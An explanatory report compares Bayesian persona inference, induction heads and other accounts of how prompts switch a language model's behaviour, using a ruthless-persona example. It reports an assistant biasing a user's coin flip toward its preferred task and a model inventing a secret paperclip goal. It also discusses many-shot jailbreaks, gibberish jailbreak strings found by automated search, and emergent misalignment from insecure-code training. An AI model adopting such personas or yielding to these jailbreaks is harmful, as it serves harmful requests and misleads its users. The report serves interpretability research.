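# Task vectors, induction heads and persona directions compared with Bayesian inference as explanations of how context changes a language model's behaviour

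## How a prompt changes a language model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next small piece of text. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on the text it is given, called the prompt or context. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model's behaviour can still vary greatly between prompts. If a prompt contains three French sentences with English translations, followed by a fourth without one, a model that might otherwise have continued in French will translate the fourth sentence. If the prompt is a page of pirate dialogue, the model will write more pirate dialogue. *Mode switching* means a change in task, style or persona caused only by the context.

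*In-context learning* is the more common term, and its meaning is similar. A model learns in context when material in the prompt leads it to adopt a behaviour or improve at one, without any update to its weights. The term spread with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown's team found that larger models made better use of the prompt, according to The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. But GPT-3 got no clear benefit from examples on Winograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and the benefit on commonsense reasoning was mixed.

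Whether a model "learns" from examples in its prompt is disputed. Sewon Min, a researcher interviewed by The Gradient, reserves the word for changes to the weights and thinks that examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate an ability it already has. The article takes no side but describes larger models that follow examples with deliberately flipped labels, even though their training suggested the labels meant something else. This behaviour looks more like learning than like locating an existing ability.

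### A ruthless character

Suppose a prompt contains N yes/no questions, each asking whether the model would say a particular statement, with answers that a ruthless character would give. For example, the answer is Yes for "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" and No for "I would hand in a lost wallet even if nobody saw me find it". The prompt ends with a new question for the model to answer. When N is zero, a chat assistant gives its default answers, which are roughly those of a decent and slightly cautious person, but when N is large enough, it answers as the ruthless character would. This report compares explanations of how the prompt can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

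In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran this test with sets of 1,000 questions each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism. They varied N from 0 to 128, drew 100 random sequences of examples for each setting, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to Yes and No. The in-character answer was Yes for half the questions in each set and No for the other half. A model that always answered Yes would match the character only half the time, so a good score requires some sensitivity to what each question means.

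In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probability of the in-character answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the character after only a few examples. Bigelow and colleagues left more capable models to future work.

Training produces the default behaviour that the examples have to overcome. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been trained to predict text, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had a further stage of training called post-training, gives two sentences and stops. Developers also use post-training to give a model a stable personality, which changes the model's weights.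 A user who starts a request with "Acting as a burnt out employee" also changes the personality, but only through the context. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas to which models initially assign low probability, which leaves plenty of room to observe the switch.

The same thing happens with stories, even when the prompt contains no questions. If a fairy tale's talking fox starts leaving teeth on the princess's windowsill, a model will probably continue the story as horror without being told to change genre. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) relies on this ability to continue a text in kind. It has models continue human stories cut off at one of four points, with base models given only the raw text.

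### Inside a transformer

Explaining the switch requires looking at the network, which in practice is nearly always a transformer. According to Lambert, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are most often "decoder-only" transformers. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. "The model answers Yes" means that the token Yes gets most of the probability at the position just after the last question.

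Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*. In each layer an attention block and a feed-forward block compute something from the vector and add the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the *residual stream*. Each token position has its own, which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the transformer as a set of parallel processing streams. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and later layers take their input from the sum.

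The attention block consists of many *attention heads* working in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) separates a head's work into two parts. First, the head uses one pair of matrices to score the current position against itself and every earlier position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each position contributes to the head's output. Second, the head multiplies the vectors at those positions by another pair of matrices, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers call this multiplication and addition "reading" and "writing". The feed-forward block, by contrast, handles each position on its own.

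Under every explanation of mode switching, the ruthless examples in the running example can affect the new answer only through attention heads. The model's answer comes from the stream at the last position, the N earlier answers are at other positions, and only attention moves information between positions. Feed-forward blocks may still do a lot of computation before and after attention moves the information.

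After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last vector into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues show that, because the last vector is a sum, each logit can also be written as a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with one contribution from every head, one from every feed-forward block and one from the original token. A researcher can therefore measure how much a particular head contributed directly to the logit for Yes. The head can also affect the output indirectly, by changing what later components do.

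### Four ways to test a component

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it runs, such as the contents of the residual stream. Most of the evidence about what the parts of a model do comes from four kinds of experiment on activations.

The least invasive method is the *linear probe*. A researcher runs many prompts through the model, some with ruthless answers and some with ordinary ones, saves the residual stream at a chosen layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, and add that a probe sometimes learns the task from its own training data and reveals little about the network.

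*Ablation* disables a component to see what depends on it. Researchers can set a head's output to zero or replace it with the head's average output, which keeps its usual contribution but removes anything specific to this prompt. If the ruthless answers revert to the default, the switch depended on that head. If the answers stay ruthless, the result is harder to interpret, because another head may have the same effect.

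In *activation patching*, the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses a clean and a corrupted input that differ in a controlled way. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and, at a given layer, substitutes the activations from the clean run. In the running example, the clean prompt would contain the ruthless answers, and the corrupted prompt would contain the same questions with the assistant's ordinary answers. If a patch at layer 15 makes the model answer the new question ruthlessly, then the stream at that layer carries the information needed to produce the switch.

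The best-known case concerns a fact rather than a persona. Kevin Meng and colleagues (Zhang and colleagues summarise the experiment) added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model no longer gave a high probability to "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. The high probability returned when they restored either feed-forward blocks at the name's tokens, in fairly early layers, or attention blocks at the final token, in later layers. This suggests that the model retrieves the fact at the name and then moves it to the final token, where it makes its prediction.

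*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls patching the gold standard for finding causes, but notes that it takes a lot of computation when there are many components to test. Patching results can also vary a lot with the choice of prompts and measure, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes in a review of earlier methodological work. A successful patch shows a causal contribution under one set-up, not the model's whole algorithm. For example, if the corrupted prompt had random answers instead of the assistant's, the patch would test for the difference between a consistent character and no character, rather than between one character and another, and different layers might well be important.

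*Steering* keeps the model's existing activations and adds a vector to them, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model runs. Researchers commonly compute this vector, as Bigelow and colleagues did, by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. If the steered model gives ruthless answers with no examples in the prompt, then adding the vector is enough to produce the behaviour. Steering alone can't show whether the N examples work by shifting the activations in the same direction. The vector may also partly represent other traits, in which case, as Zhang and colleagues warn, adding it has unintended side effects.

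### The vocabulary of Bayes' rule

The experiments above concern parts of the model. We can also describe the switch in behaviour as reasoning under uncertainty, without mentioning any parts. This requires a few terms from probability theory.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about who is answering the questions: the ordinary assistant or the ruthless character. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any examples, and for a chat model it is low for the ruthless character. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed answers if a given hypothesis is true. The ruthless character would very probably give these N answers, and the assistant very probably wouldn't. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis given the answers, and Bayes' rule computes it from the prior and the likelihood. Papers in this field often call the probability of a persona the model's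 "belief" in it, which doesn't have to imply conviction or awareness.

In the Bayesian account, the answer to a new question is an average of what each of the two characters would say, weighted by the posterior probability that each is the one answering. The same belief about the character can therefore produce a Yes to one statement and a No to the next.

*Log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses, are often easier to work with. At zero the hypotheses are equally probable, and below zero the assistant is more probable. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so each ruthless answer moves the total towards the character. As the log odds rise steadily, the probability rises unevenly. One more example changes the probability a lot when the log odds are near zero, but very little when they are far above or below it.

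Bigelow and colleagues found this slow, fast, level pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and interpret it this way. On its own, the pattern is weak evidence for that interpretation. The log odds of Yes against No are the difference between the two tokens' logits, and softmax turns any steadily growing difference into the same S-shaped curve, whether the network compares hypotheses or does something much cruder.

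### Five explanations

The *latent-inference account* is a literal reading of the probabilistic description, in which the model weighs hypotheses about the hidden source of the text and predicts from the weighted mixture. A second explanation is based on *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. A third is that the model compresses the examples into a *task vector*, an activation vector that can trigger the same behaviour in a prompt without examples. Some researchers argue that processing the examples resembles a few steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training, but with changes to the activations instead of the weights. The *persona direction* explanation is that character traits correspond to directions in activation space, and the examples move the residual stream along the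 direction for ruthlessness.

The latent-inference account describes a calculation without specifying how the network performs it, whereas the other accounts describe mechanisms. Finding a copying head at work in the running example, for instance, would do little by itself to settle whether the network performs inference, because the head could be part of that inference or something the network uses instead.

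## The view that the model infers a hidden source of the text

The latent-inference account starts from the training data rather than the parts of the network. Every document a model learns from has a source, such as a biographer, a forum troll or a physics teacher setting an exam. The text may never name its source, but the source affects every sentence, so a reader who infers it from the first paragraph will predict the second better. The same is true of a network trained only to predict the next token. On this view, the ruthless answers in a prompt change the model's behaviour because they are evidence about who is answering.

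*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why GPT-3 can learn from a list of examples in its prompt, although OpenAI never trained it to do so. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", it gives "Polish" the highest probability. Its training data included biographies, which tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict a biography well, a model must recognise it as one, and Xie and colleagues proposed that the same ability lets GPT-3 complete the list.

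### Documents drawn from hidden concepts

The theory uses an imaginary training set generated by a mixture of *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model produces text by moving through a series of states that a reader can't see. Each state emits a token, and a table gives the probability of each next state. In this theory, a *concept* is whatever determines that table. Each document uses a single concept, drawn at random. "Biography" could be one concept, with a table that makes a nationality likely after a name.

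Suppose a model predicts such documents as well as any model could. For a prompt x and a possible next token y, probability theory then fixes its output:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) · p(c | x), summed over all concepts c

Here p(c | x) is the posterior probability of a concept given the prompt, and p(y | c, x) is the probability that this concept would produce y next. The formula is the weighted average from the previous section, with concepts in place of characters. A predictor that ignored the prompt's evidence about c would make worse predictions, so an ideal predictor must infer the concept, at least in the sense that its outputs match the formula.

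A list of examples, however, is improbable even under the right concept, because biographies hardly ever go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can still get the answer right. For each rival concept, they divide the probability of the whole prompt under the rival by its probability under the true concept. They write this ratio as exp(n · r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log ratio per example. If r converges to a negative number as n grows, the ratio shrinks exponentially and the rival's weight in the average approaches zero.

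Whether r is negative depends on a condition called *distinguishability*. Within each example, the true concept predicts the tokens better on average than the rival does. Xie and colleagues measure this advantage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The unnatural joins between examples add errors that may favour the rival. The condition holds if, for every rival, the advantage within an example exceeds a bound on these errors. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add tokens without adding joins.

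The theorem also assumes that the true concept is in the training mixture. Under that concept, any hidden state must have some minimum chance of following any other, so that an unusual transition between examples never makes the prompt impossible. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not be strong evidence for one concept, and the model must fit the training distribution exactly. The ideal predictor's top answer then converges on the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. Xie and colleagues also show, under further assumptions, that if some concepts are too alike to distinguish, the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

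"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" also reports experiments on networks trained on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens, drawn from five concepts. Small transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time) completed prompts more accurately as the examples became longer and more numerous. In the control experiments, a transformer trained on a single concept gained nothing from examples, and neither did one trained on random text that contained every possible transition between tokens. The ability to use examples therefore depended on training on a mixture of concepts, as the theory predicts.

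Transformers trained on the full mixture also failed on prompts from concepts that were not in it. If large models work the same way, a model could take on the ruthless character only if its training text included something similar, or perhaps pieces it could combine to form that character.

### Why a gradual change in evidence looks sudden

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the ruthless character. Suppose also that the character would give an in-character answer to each question with probability 0.8, and the ordinary assistant would do so with probability 0.2. Each such answer is four times as likely under the character, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the character's favour by four. After n such answers, the posterior probability of the character is 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 99). The last column of the table averages the two hypotheses' predictions for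 the next question, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

| Answers in the prompt | Log odds for the character | Posterior for the character | Probability of an in-character answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −3.21 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −1.82 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.72 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

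Each answer adds the same amount, about 1.39, to the log odds. The posterior p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of log odds, so it rises by only 3 percentage points with the first answer but by 33 with the fourth, which takes the log odds past zero. Someone who saw only the model's replies would notice little change over the first two answers and then an apparent change of personality over the next two.

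Lowering the prior odds to 1 to 9,999 would delay the switch by three or four answers but leave it just as steep. Weaker evidence would delay the switch and also flatten the curve. If each answer were only 1.2 times as likely under the character, the odds would take about 25 answers to become even. The calculation treats the answers as independent once the character is known, but five rewordings of one question would be weaker evidence than five different questions.

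A researcher who can adjust both numbers freely can fit many S-shaped curves after seeing the data. Bigelow and colleagues, who ran the ruthless-character test, tested the account more strictly by fitting a single model of this kind to the effects of examples and steering together.

Another experiment, reported in the LessWrong forum post *I am large, I contain multitudes*, resembles the calculation quite closely. It tested whether binary answers alone could convey a persona, with no training. The experimenters measured how far the answers shifted a model's probabilities from an aligned persona's typical replies towards a misaligned one's, and subtracted the shift that random answers caused. The answers did convey information about the persona, but the experimenters amplified the effect by selecting questions on which the personas differed, which in Bayesian terms are questions with a high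 likelihood ratio.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tracks the change token by token. The experimenters had a model write in each of three roles, then measured the surprise of each token, meaning how low a probability the same model gave it, when the instructions described only a helpful assistant. For all three roles, surprise was high for the opening tokens and approached the level measured under the original role instructions within several dozen tokens. The paper's speculative interpretation is that the posterior moves from the Assistant to the role.

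The measurements fit that interpretation but favour it only slightly. Copying words and phrases from earlier in the text would also make later text less surprising. The curves are running averages from the first token, so they would fall gradually even if the model had adjusted almost immediately.

### The random-label experiment of 2022

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) provided early support for the latent-inference account. It tested six language models, now several generations old, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two methods of prediction for each. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and the experiment replaced their correct labels with labels picked at random from the task's set of labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases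 and usually stayed well above performance with no examples.

Other changes often lowered performance more. Swapping the example texts for random sentences from elsewhere lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Without the pairing of texts and labels, the examples gave little or no benefit. Based on these results, Min and colleagues think that examples mostly help the model locate an ability it already has. They add that a model may ignore the pairings in the prompt.

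A blog post from Stanford's AI lab, described in The Gradient, connected this result to the theory of Xie and colleagues. The topic of the texts, the set of labels and the format are all evidence about the concept, so a model can identify "sorting reviews by sentiment" even from mislabelled reviews. Wrong labels should still be some evidence against that concept, but the model can infer it anyway if no other concept in the training data explains the prompt better.

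The finding had exceptions even in 2022. Random labels lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases, and Min and colleagues cite later work in which reversed labels substantially reduced performance. As the previous section mentioned, larger models can follow reversed labels.

The result also shouldn't hold for the ruthless character. In that test, the character would answer Yes to half the questions, and the format is the same whoever is answering. Apart from anything the choice of questions reveals, only which answer goes with which statement identifies the character. Random answers should therefore leave a chat model close to its default.

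### Characters as hypotheses

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (February 2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, apply this way of thinking to chat assistants. They compare a language model to an author, because it has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in human writing to predict that writing. In their account, post-training then refines one character, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

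The formal statement in *The persona selection model* closely parallels Bayes' rule. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, gives it a distribution over personas. Each post-training example, an input paired with a response, raises the probability of the personas that would have responded that way and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, and a conversation can narrow it further. The post applies this to *many-shot jailbreaks*, prompts full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Such a prompt is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The ruthless answers in the running example would work the same way. The low prior of 1 to 99 would then summarise evidence from earlier training, most of which favoured a decent assistant.

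Much of the supporting evidence comes from changes to the model's weights. Models trained to write insecure code can later express a wish to harm people, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training raises the probability of malicious personas. If this is right, the same code should have no such effect when the user asks for it, because then it only shows that the Assistant follows instructions. Experiments have confirmed this prediction. Marks and colleagues also cite persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that both training and examples in a prompt can shift.

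In one demonstration that changed only the context, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock goal of dangerous AIs in thought experiments and stories. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training gave the model this goal. They think the model filled in a plausible secret for the kind of AI character the sentence implied.

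In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the internal features that control misalignment, and found stories of villains and domination. Training models on those human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training on synthetic instructions and responses derived from the same content did. The persona selection model can explain this difference, because a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is evidence about the villain. However, that explanation was easy to give once the result was known. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model also does not predict how coherent a persona created by training will be.

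### Behaviour that fits no character

Marks and colleagues discuss several cases in which an assistant behaves as no plausible person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered No, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Their best guess is that the model has conflicting expectations of the Assistant, namely that it is knowledgeable and that it answers No to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. They compare the result to an actor with inconsistent stage directions.

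Proponents of the persona selection model attribute some odd mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", to the limits of the underlying language model, just as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water can't write a chemist who gets it right. On this reasoning, a mistake counts against the theory only if the language model was doing something other than portraying a character as well as it could. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and any other behaviour can be attributed to a poor portrayal.

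Meaningless trigger strings are harder for this view to explain. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of broken words and punctuation that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues agree that such gibberish is hardly evidence that the Assistant is the compliant type. They suggest that the string exploits a bug in the network, and compare it to getting an author drunk. The search optimises the string to make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's", and a compliant continuation is the natural prediction after that opening. Inference can explain the continuation, but not how the gibberish produced the opening. So at least some changes of behaviour caused by context seem to begin with something other than inference.

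Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one extreme view they describe, the model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. They see little sign of an alien agent, since assistants given text outside the chat format usually continue it much as a base model would. But they also think it is too strong to treat training as only Bayesian conditioning of a predictive model.

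In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, the prompt ends partway through a user's message, just before the result of a coin flip. The message promises a harmless task if the coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. The missing word belongs to the user's message, so beliefs about the Assistant's character should not affect it. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which picture is right.

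### From an ideal predictor to a trained network

Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns a perfect predictor. The Gradient reports an objection from the researcher Gabriel Poesia that a trained transformer may differ from one. An ideal Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible error, but another model could achieve the same error without behaving the same way. If the two differed only in their internal steps, the mixture formula would still describe the model's outputs. A worse problem for the account is that two models that predict training data equally well can give different outputs on unusual prompts, such as a list of 100 questions answered by a villain.

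An undated note titled *A Research Question* illustrates this with two symbols. In each training sequence, one symbol appears either two thirds or one third of the time. The test sequence comes from a fair coin, so it contains roughly equal shares of both symbols, which neither source would tend to produce. An exact Bayesian predictor doubles the odds for a source each time the symbol it favours appears. After 100 symbols, the two counts differ by about eight on average, and a difference of eight gives odds of 256 to 1. The predictor would therefore usually be almost certain of one source and predict the wrong probabilities, although an even mixture of the two sources would give the correct ones. Long balanced sequences are so rare in training that the training objective hardly affects what a network does with them.

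Xie and colleagues' results show a similar gap between how well a network predicts ordinary text and how well it learns from examples. In one setting, an LSTM predicted held-out training text slightly worse than a 16-layer transformer, but it completed 96% of prompts correctly, compared with the transformer's 85%.

*Position* (2024) describes a transformer trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Given prompts that could not occur in that language, it completed 44% of them in line with one of the language's rules, although the training objective neither rewarded nor penalised this. The paper attributes this to the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

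*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports small experiments in which transformers settled on a single source less readily than Bayes' rule requires. The transformers also generalised sensibly to some prompts for which the posterior is undefined. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based on the training data alone explains this.

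The account is more accurate on data like the training data. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, in *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers on several families of mathematical functions at once. Wherever they could compute the exact Bayesian answer, they found evidence that high-capacity transformers matched it closely. The mixture formula therefore describes some small networks well on data with known sources. It is still a hypothesis for a commercial model reading a strange prompt. Researchers can test it directly, for instance by checking whether the model's forecasts have the martingale property that probability theory requires.

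### Which hypotheses?

Panwar's team and Xie's team knew which sources their data contained because they had built those sources. Nobody has a full list of the sources behind the text used to train large models. The calculation above used two hypotheses for convenience, but the same ruthless answers might come from a satirist, an actor filling in a personality test or a user probing the model's limits. These possibilities give similar predictions for the next question about power and money, but quite different ones for a request for medical advice. Without a list of hypotheses and their priors, the latent-inference account can explain almost any generalisation after the fact. For example, Marks and colleagues suggest that insecure code is evidence of someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic. If models trained on that code had instead become clumsy and apologetic, the same account could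 have treated the code as evidence of an incompetent programmer.

*R²A* (2026) expresses the probability of a model's behaviour by multiplying the probability that the model selects each persona by the probability that the persona would behave that way, then summing over personas. This has the same form as Xie and colleagues' formula, but it includes no rule for how evidence changes the selection.

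*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) states the full rule under the name "latent posterior model" and applies it to transformers trained on artificial sequences from a known prior. The rule is exact only with infinite data, unlimited capacity and perfect training.

*Belief state geometry of language model personas*, a Manifund funding proposal from July 2026, argues that the field lacks a formal definition of a persona and a specific theory of how models select one. The applicant reported mostly favourable early results in a toy setting and planned by October to publish a formal account of persona selection as Bayesian updating. That paper does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

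Researchers could test the idea on the ruthless character without a complete list of personas. They could instruct a model to play the character, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and do the same for the default assistant. These measurements would determine the likelihood ratio of every answer in advance. Researchers would then fit only the prior, and the same prior would have to predict when the switch occurs for every set of examples.

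## The view that the model continues patterns by copying

A model could also switch modes without weighing hypotheses about who wrote the text. It could find earlier places in the prompt that resemble the current one and make whatever came next there more likely. This is a good way to predict text because text repeats itself so much. The training set used in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) had 41.7 billion tokens, and almost a third of them completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the same stretch of text.

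### The induction circuit

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed transformers with one or two layers and no feed-forward blocks. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 attention heads mostly copied. They made a token from earlier in the text more likely to come next, but based only on which tokens generally tend to follow the current one.

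The two-layer models had a more precise mechanism. Suppose the text so far is "A B ... A", where A and B are any two tokens. Two heads in different layers make B the likely next token:

1. At B's position, a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends one place back and adds a mark to B's stream that means "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at B matches, so most of the attention goes there.
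3. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

A head's query-key part is the pair of matrices that sets its attention weights. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. Here the query carries A, and the key at B's position carries the previous-token head's record that A came before B, so B's own identity hardly affects the score. The other pair, the output-value part, uses only B's identity. A one-layer model can't do the same because no earlier layer has recorded at B's position which token came before it.

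Elhage and colleagues also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which tokens usually follow each other don't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes nothing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the core principle is the same.

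### The 2022 case for copying

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might perform most in-context learning in transformers of any size, though they called this claim preliminary. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it copied the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

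Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning was also broad. A model's *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. They compared the average loss at the 500th token of a text with the average loss at the 50th. The difference measures how much 450 more tokens of context improve the model's predictions, whatever the text is about.

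The first of their six arguments concerns timing. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed over the same period. Predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book also changed as expected if the models were copying. Models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

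Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to let each key include part of the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to form an induction head. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models went through it earlier. For their third argument, they ablated attention heads and found that induction heads produced nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models. In small models with feed-forward blocks, the ablations gave only suggestive evidence of how much induction heads contributed, and they did no ablations on the full-scale models.

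The remaining arguments extend the claim to large models. Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model also matched more abstract patterns, which the known mechanism could in principle support, and small and large models looked alike on the measurements Olsson and colleagues made. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.

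There is a reason to doubt the measure: a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both scored about 0.4 nats, although larger models generally make much better use of examples. Şahin and colleagues later found that the measure mostly reflects copying. They trained one model normally and another without any training signal from tokens that completed a repeated pair. Partway through training, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 94% of the time and the other model only 13%.

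The second model never went through the abrupt change, but it still learned from examples. It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model, on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than finding it in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it outperformed the normal model, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. It still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn from examples without them.

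Crosbie and Shutova, cited in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), found that ablating the strongest induction heads in trained models lowers scores on language tasks. Heads of another kind may matter more. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, disabling the feed-forward block in the top induction head's layer hurt copying about as much as disabling the head, or more.

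### Heads that match by meaning

Exact repetition is too narrow to explain most mode switching. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a looser rule, in which the model finds an earlier token similar to the current one and raises the probability of tokens similar to the one that followed it. They compare this to nearest-neighbour prediction, which predicts a new case from the most similar old ones.

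Olsson and colleagues found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that behave this way. When the prompt gave a sentence in English and then in French and German, one head tended to attend to the earlier word whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same category. For "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to a different category. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal.

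*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers found *concept induction heads*, which copy whole words or names, alongside token heads, which copy one token at a time. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads damaged the model's ability to translate and produce synonyms, but not its ability to copy verbatim. Ablating the token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat.

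Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt about the word "child" and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads had transferred the word's meaning, and the rest of the network expressed it in the second prompt's target language.

### Copying without a speaker

With looser matching, copying can explain much of mode switching. If every sentence in a prompt ends after four or five words, a position four words into a new sentence resembles many earlier positions where a full stop came next. A head that matches those positions makes a full stop more likely, so the reply's sentences are short too. Each one joins the context and becomes another example to copy. Similarly, a prompt with 20 Yes answers makes another Yes more likely. Neither effect requires the network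 to represent a speaker, whether terse or agreeable.

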